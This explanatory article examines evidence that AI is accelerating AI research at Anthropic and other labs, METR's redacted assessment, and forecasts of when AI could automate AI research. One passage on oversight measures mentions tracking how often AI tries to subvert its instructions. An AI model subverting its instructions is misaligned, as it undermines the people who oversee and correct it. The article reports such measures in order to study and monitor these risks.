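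METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this conclusion is among the hardest for readers to check.

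METR could at least disclose where the redactions mattered, and it kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Most of the team settled on a figure close to the public one after seeing the redacted evidence, which is somewhat reassuring, but METR warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

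### Is AI the cause?

METR's 80% figure is a subjective estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI as of October 2026. It does not mean that AI does 80% of Anthropic's research. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and it found no consensus among Anthropic's staff about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

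METR's interviews suggest how AI could speed up AI progress. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. This is a gain beyond finishing the same tasks sooner, and it would help even if total research hours stayed the same. But another interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

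In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If all research labour became 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress almost four times faster, about twice what METR found. Either the staff overestimated their speed, as the developers in METR's early productivity trial did, or more of their work depends on things AI has not sped up.

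AI's contribution still depends heavily on people. METR reported that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

### Anthropic's own estimates

In April, Anthropic said AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, with gains mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, according to Brinsa, the company's public report described a considerable speed-up of less than a factor of two.

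The fuller version that METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall figure above two seemed plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

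The two estimates disagree less than they appear to, because Anthropic's factor covers only the effect of AI, while METR's doubling includes every cause. Attributing 80% of METR's increase to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.8, which is consistent with Anthropic's public statement. The difference would matter more if a company promised stricter precautions at a speed-up of exactly two, since neither method is precise enough to tell 1.8 from 2.1.

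METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the staff survey behind the company's conclusion provided little evidence because it had too few participants, coarse answer options and misleading framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also said the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

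Anthropic has since begun to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude can do most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share over time. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which can assess far more work than people could review. But a model may accept a confident summary without checking it, or miss an engineer's contribution made in conversation. If such errors stayed about the same from February to August, the estimated rise would be more reliable than the estimated level. A change in how staff recorded their work, or in the model doing the rating, could distort the rise too.

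By Amdahl's law, speeding up 26% of the work would not be enough by itself to double the pace. If that part took people no time and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be about 1.35 times faster. AI must also be speeding up work that people still lead, or other factors must be contributing. Some of the work Claude leads may also replace no human effort, because Anthropic would not have done it otherwise, as with the 800 fixes in April.

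### Different answers at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment. A small effect on the overall pace would not be surprising, because people were still involved in most of Google's code changes.

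Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly to mean AI helping to build its successors. AI could contribute a great deal in that sense without making the index rise faster, if progress was getting harder and would otherwise have slowed. The lab may also have changed its view after seeing newer results. The October finding deserves more weight on the question of pace because it rests on a measured trend.

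OpenAI wrote in September that research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace of research probably would not keep up with the growth in its code and experiments. It still thought agents were meaningfully accelerating its research.

In its November report, OpenAI also tracked its own index, the OpenAI ECI, as a measure of research output alongside lines of code and experiments. Only the index measures the models that the research produces, so it is the best of the three for judging progress. But it cannot show what caused a rise, and OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period. Companies may also use different benchmarks in their indexes, so a steeper line for one company does not prove that it is progressing faster than another.

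### Explanations other than AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, supported this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computation, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

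Kaplan's account makes larger training runs an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that AI found the better methods. If algorithms were already the main source of progress before AI could do much research, people must have produced much of that progress. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026) builds on that last point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace, with 55% of the effect (on a logarithmic scale) due to labour. If this combination of more labour and more compute produced the whole 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's labour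 would account for 44% of the acceleration and the extra compute for 36%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a lab can expand its experiments without training its main models on more compute. But Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and data on what Anthropic did would be much stronger evidence. The split between AI and compute also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still helped cause the purchase. Tadepalli separates the two because regulators could restrict research compute, which would slow progress more if compute explains much of the acceleration.

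Errors in the scores of older models could also exaggerate the change. If a lab's index rises 16 points in one year and 22 in the next, progress is 1.4 times faster in the second year. But if the score at the end of the first year is measured three points too low, the rises appear to be 13 and 25, and progress appears 1.9 times faster. METR considered understated early scores one possible reason for the gap between its Anthropic-only figure and the 1.4 it found for all developers. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

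The gap may also exist because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, rivals' scores could be a poor guide to capability, and the Anthropic-only trend might be a better one. But if Anthropic began tuning more heavily after October 2025, its index would have risen faster without an equal gain in useful ability. Better results on private tasks that no lab had trained for would help rule this out.

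Reasoning models are a less convincing explanation for this change. Epoch AI found that they seemed to drive the earlier industry-wide speed-up, but OpenAI introduced them in 2024, during METR's comparison period, so the old rate already includes some of their effect. Labs could still have found better ways to train them after October 2025, which would count as algorithmic progress whether people or AI made the discovery.

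These objections cast more doubt on a precise doubling than on the claim that AI is helping. The interviews, the rise in research output and most versions of the index are consistent with AI modestly speeding up progress at Anthropic. The 80% share is much less certain, because Anthropic's public data do not separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring, research compute and people's own discoveries.

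### What companies could publish

Several of these disputes persist because labs do not publish figures they could collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies should track together, since none is reliable enough alone. The easier ones include the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute, and the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on chips and other equipment instead of pay. If the capital share rises while the number of researchers falls, machines may be replacing people, though more expensive chips could also raise the capital share.

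They also want companies to record how researchers spend their time. These records would improve estimates like Kwa's, which depend on how much of a researcher's job was coding before AI, and would show whether researchers now spend their days reviewing AI's work. Measuring safety and capabilities research separately would show whether AI speeds up both equally.

Other proposed measures concern oversight, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it is allowed to do without approval, and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. That would partly answer Anthropic's concern about helping competitors, although a total for only a few companies might still reveal a good deal about each.

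Anthropic proposes measuring how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could not verify the split.

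Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company log the chip-hours, type of work and model for every computing job, and publish how its total compute is split between types of work. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute at a company that is not trying to slow down and 20% at one that is. Researchers could disguise one kind of work as another, but Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Monthly figures would also show whether Anthropic's research compute grew as Tadepalli supposes.

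OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring the models instead, by their pretraining loss. This is how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November he published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that labs agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a lab could stay within the limit while its finished models became much better at research.

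## What do forecasters conclude from the trends?

If the time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, the best public models will complete half of all software tasks that take a person a working month by about September 2027. Forecasters disagree much more about what would follow. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. A simple model by a METR researcher puts 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and a panel of experts gave 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals at all non-physical work. These forecasts concern different milestones, and the forecasters also disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development.

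### From 27 hours to a working month

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, so the number of doublings still to come before a working month of 167 hours is

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6.

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, these doublings take nine and a half months and end in early September 2027. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, they take about 18 months and end in June 2028. An error in the starting point matters less, because a true horizon half as long would add only one doubling.

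Requiring 80% success delays the date further. If the best models' success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, their 80% horizon in November was about 5 hours, which would have to double 5.1 times to reach a working month.

Real work may also lag behind the tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. A threefold gap adds 1.6 doublings:

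| Milestone for a working month | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's tasks | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 50% success, real work three times harder | 4.2 | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80% success on METR's tasks | 5.1 | May 2028 | November 2029 |
| 80% success, real work three times harder | 6.7 | November 2028 | October 2030 |

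With the 33-fold gap that Naam infers from OpenAI's data, the November 2028 date in the last row would move to the end of 2029.

AI has probably already reached a time horizon of one working month on some kinds of work. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. At that ratio, a model needs a horizon of about eight hours on METR's suite to reach a working month on such tasks, and METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours in early 2026. A forecast of "month-long tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of task and the success rate.

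### Steady, faster or slower

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. The main argument for this assumption is that growth has stayed exponential as the horizon has risen from seconds to many hours. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many measures of AI.

Task length would grow faster than exponentially if each doubling took less time than the one before. This could happen because better models speed up AI research, or because very long tasks are easier to split up. Cotra points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) that a team can usefully divide a month-long project but not an hour of debugging. If most large projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably handle 80 hours of work might handle projects of any size by passing pieces to one another. Cotra doubts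 that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model that succeeded more than half the time at every length would have no finite horizon. If AI ever gets that good, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady exponential.

The argument for a slowdown is that labs cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning quickly. A lab that uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that share by 25 before it reaches half the total. After that, the lab can expand reinforcement learning only slightly faster than it adds chips, and the doubling time for task length could rise back towards seven months. METR's November figure shows no clear sign of this yet. The LessWrong post that predicted the slowdown also argued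 that labs cannot keep expanding their total compute at the current rate long after 2030, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars.

The shape of the curve matters little for near milestones and a great deal for distant ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time, the same time or 10% more time than the one before:

| Time per doubling | 50% success on a working month | 80% success on a working year |
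|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% each time | 8.7 months | 21.5 months (September 2028) |
| Stays the same | 9.5 months | 31 months (June 2029) |
| Rises by 10% each time | 10.3 months | 46 months (September 2030) |

In the top row, the doubling times keep shrinking and add up to 36 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. Observations over the next nine months could hardly distinguish the three cases, even though their dates for year-long tasks are two years apart.

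### How the AI Futures Project's model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to connect time horizons to AI's effect on AI research by predicting a series of milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another, covering research as a whole, is a superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

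The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A method that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute. The simulation repeats a loop:

1. Effective compute determines how capable AI is, and so how much of the coding it can do.
2. The coding done by people and AI, the compute available for experiments and the quality of research judgement determine how quickly better methods appear.
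3. Better methods and additional chips raise effective compute.

The forecasters set a range for each of the model's parameters, many of them by judgement, and run the simulation many times with different values. The forecast is the spread of dates across the runs.

Forecasters originally used the time horizon to set the capability an automated coder would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

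METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticises this use of the horizon. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and the one that controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially can by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By August, the AI Futures model's creators had reached a similar view, writing that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

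They therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The wait is then

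5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Subtracting one makes the formula count only the gain, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up engineers today. If they are already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the wait is 13 months, until September 2027. If they are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound because of METR's second trial, the wait is more than 44 months, until spring 2030. Surveys and trials have not narrowed that range much.

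In August, the three forecasters' own medians for an automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three ways of setting the requirement gave him similar dates. He had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

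### Where the 1.7 comes from

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

The figure follows from two of METR's estimates. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reproduces a METR chart on which the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase in pace. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level. Taking 80% on a logarithmic scale instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

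Both inputs are uncertain, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence. METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI's labour caused the same 80% of that speed-up, the AI-driven acceleration would be about 1.2 to 2.6. If it caused only 44%, as Tadepalli's argument about research compute suggests, the estimate of 1.7 would fall to between 1.3 and 1.4.

### Why a 1.7-fold pace takes more than a 1.7-fold gain in productivity

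Researchers' work is only one of the things that make AI better, so a given rise in the overall pace requires a larger rise in their output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case of a doubled pace:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to provide the whole speed-up, so they must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
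2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Sustaining the pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, and Cotra's rough guess is about 10 times.

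Her range implies that better methods normally provide between half and two-thirds of progress. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, methods would have to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which would require 4 to 6 times as much research labour, or more if discoveries become harder. If every researcher became 1.7 times as productive, methods would improve about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by only 15% to 20%.

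Cotra compares a tenfold rise in labour to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day. That is worth more than having ten times the staff, because ten people spend much of their time coordinating. She notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

Other formulas give smaller numbers. Under Greenblatt's, which Kwa and Tadepalli use, 1.7 times the pace requires only 2.6 times the labour. Forecasters who accept the same estimate from METR can therefore disagree by a factor of two or more about how much AI is helping now, which affects how soon they expect AI to replace researchers.

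### Why the authors now expect 2027

The 1.7 figure surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November, and only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

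They compared several methods of dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
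| Use a toy model of self-reinforcing software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates because the later one allows for uncertainty in its parameters. For the February date, the forecasters filtered the simulated runs of their existing model, keeping only those whose acceleration in November 2026 matched the estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026, a higher starting point than in the straight-line method. The model also includes the extra speed from further automation, which the straight line leaves out. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

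These methods are less independent of each other than the table suggests. Several depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of that data, and two use staff reports of uplift. Filtering also assumes that the 1.7 is correct. When a model assigns an observation a probability below 4%, either the observation or the model may be wrong, and the surviving runs are informative only if both are about right. The forecasters looked for the flaw in their model without reaching strong conclusions, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Their revision is good evidence that 2027 is possible, but weaker evidence that it is likely.

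In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after months of ignoring similar statements from the labs.

A superhuman AI researcher might also arrive without setting off runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two by tracing a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings greatly raised his estimate of how much research labour AI does, but only slightly changed his view of how much that labour adds to total effort. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled without a shortage of compute stopping it, which counts against strong versions of the argument that compute limits progress, but a shortage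 could still appear later.

Some better methods work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If a shortage of chips stopped training runs from growing, researchers would gain less from such methods than they have in the past. Davidson expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

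### METR's simpler model

Kwa designed his own model in February 2026 to be easier to understand and deliberately conservative. It has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon. Its two equations are

rate of change of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = σ(*v*(log(*CS*) − log *E*)).

- *S* is the efficiency of AI methods, *C* is compute, and *CS* is effective compute.
- *L* is human labour, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
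- *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises beyond that.
- α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find.
- σ is the S-shaped curve used for the capability index.

When AI takes over some of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest. Automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In this model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always remain the bottleneck.

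The median run of Kwa's model passes 99% automation in 2032. The two parameters that matter most are *v* and β. Within Kwa's range for *v*, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes from about a thousand to over 200 million times as much. Kwa nevertheless thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people slow development or progress hits a wall, meaning that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and labs find no new way to turn resources into better models.

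Most of the gap between Kwa's forecast of 2032 and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 seems to come from newer evidence. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which in his model means a labour gain of 1.3 to 2 times. Cotra's November estimates of a 4 to 10 times gain would mean 75% to 90% of tasks. If automation at Anthropic rose from the middle of Kwa's range to those levels in ten months, and continued along the S-shaped curve at the same speed, it would reach 99% between the summers of 2027 and 2028. This calculation is rough and depends on redacted evidence about one company, but it suggests that a simple, conservative model would also give early dates if Cotra's estimates are right.

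### Why a panel of experts gave 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist, defined as a commercially available AI system that

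- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job; and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the arrival of AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Each group gave a median probability of 80% that AGI arrives before 2100. Without assuming this, the experts' median date would be later, probably in the second half of the 2050s.

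AGI in this sense requires much more than a superhuman AI researcher, because an AI could run a lab's research and still do badly at some part of law or sales. Such a system would also not meet the panel's milestone if a company kept it to itself or found it too expensive to sell. The panel answered before METR's work at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project based its dates on the assumption that nobody slows development on purpose.

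Panellists had to predict when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expected AGI in 2035 might give a later year if they thought their colleagues would be slow to accept it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of a misunderstanding over a similarly worded question.

Even so, the different questions probably explain only part of the gap of more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar for ability than the panel's. Sentinel, another forecasting team, gave a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. That milestone is also harder than the panel's, yet Sentinel's date is 11 years earlier.

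For people who expect AI that does research to improve AI very quickly, the broad milestone comes soon after the narrow one, so it hardly matters which one forecasters are asked about. Many panellists may not expect this. In a 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters considered a future in which tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that even in that future, the median chance they gave of AI progress becoming three times as fast was only 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

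The panel's short-term forecasts give a reason to doubt its long-term ones. In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight by about February 2027. The superforecasters gave 2028, which is closer to the trend but still later. The panel could underestimate software skills and still be right that other work will take decades, so these misses do not show that 2050 is wrong.

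### How earlier forecasts turned out

The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) projected a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. That now looks too late, since even a return to the seven-month doubling time would get there in mid-2028. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.9 hours in March 2025, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by November 2026. The four-month doubling time that the paper suggested more tentatively would have produced about 29 hours, close to the 27 hours METR measured on its new tasks.

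The scenario *AI 2027* at first made the opposite error and overestimated progress. A curve published with it put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5, and a commenter on the thread started by tdko called this strong evidence against the curve. Another pointed out that for the scenario to hold, a model had to score 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of that month, and the best score at the time was about 75%. In May 2026, the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was still under four hours.

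By the time the scenario came out, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, though he still thought 2027 the most likely single year. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. By August 2026, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. These estimates can both be true if AI helps research more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed. Otherwise, the acceleration estimate, which is based on METR's report, is too high.

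GPT-5's modest result led some forecasters to expect slower progress. ryan_greenblatt thought in August 2025 that 80% reliability on month-long tasks was unlikely by the start of 2028. The recent trend is much faster than what he had seen at the time, but if it continues, AI will reach that milestone only in May 2028, so his forecast could still be right.

A related forecast proved too low within months. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). Their median forecast was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

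In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and it could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

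The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. At the current growth rate, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is still inside her January range and about a third of her revised guess. She had roughly quadrupled her forecast because of a single model, whose estimated horizon had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the best measurement available, her original forecast was closer than the revision, though METR's new tasks may be harder than those she had in mind, so the horizon on the old suite could be longer.
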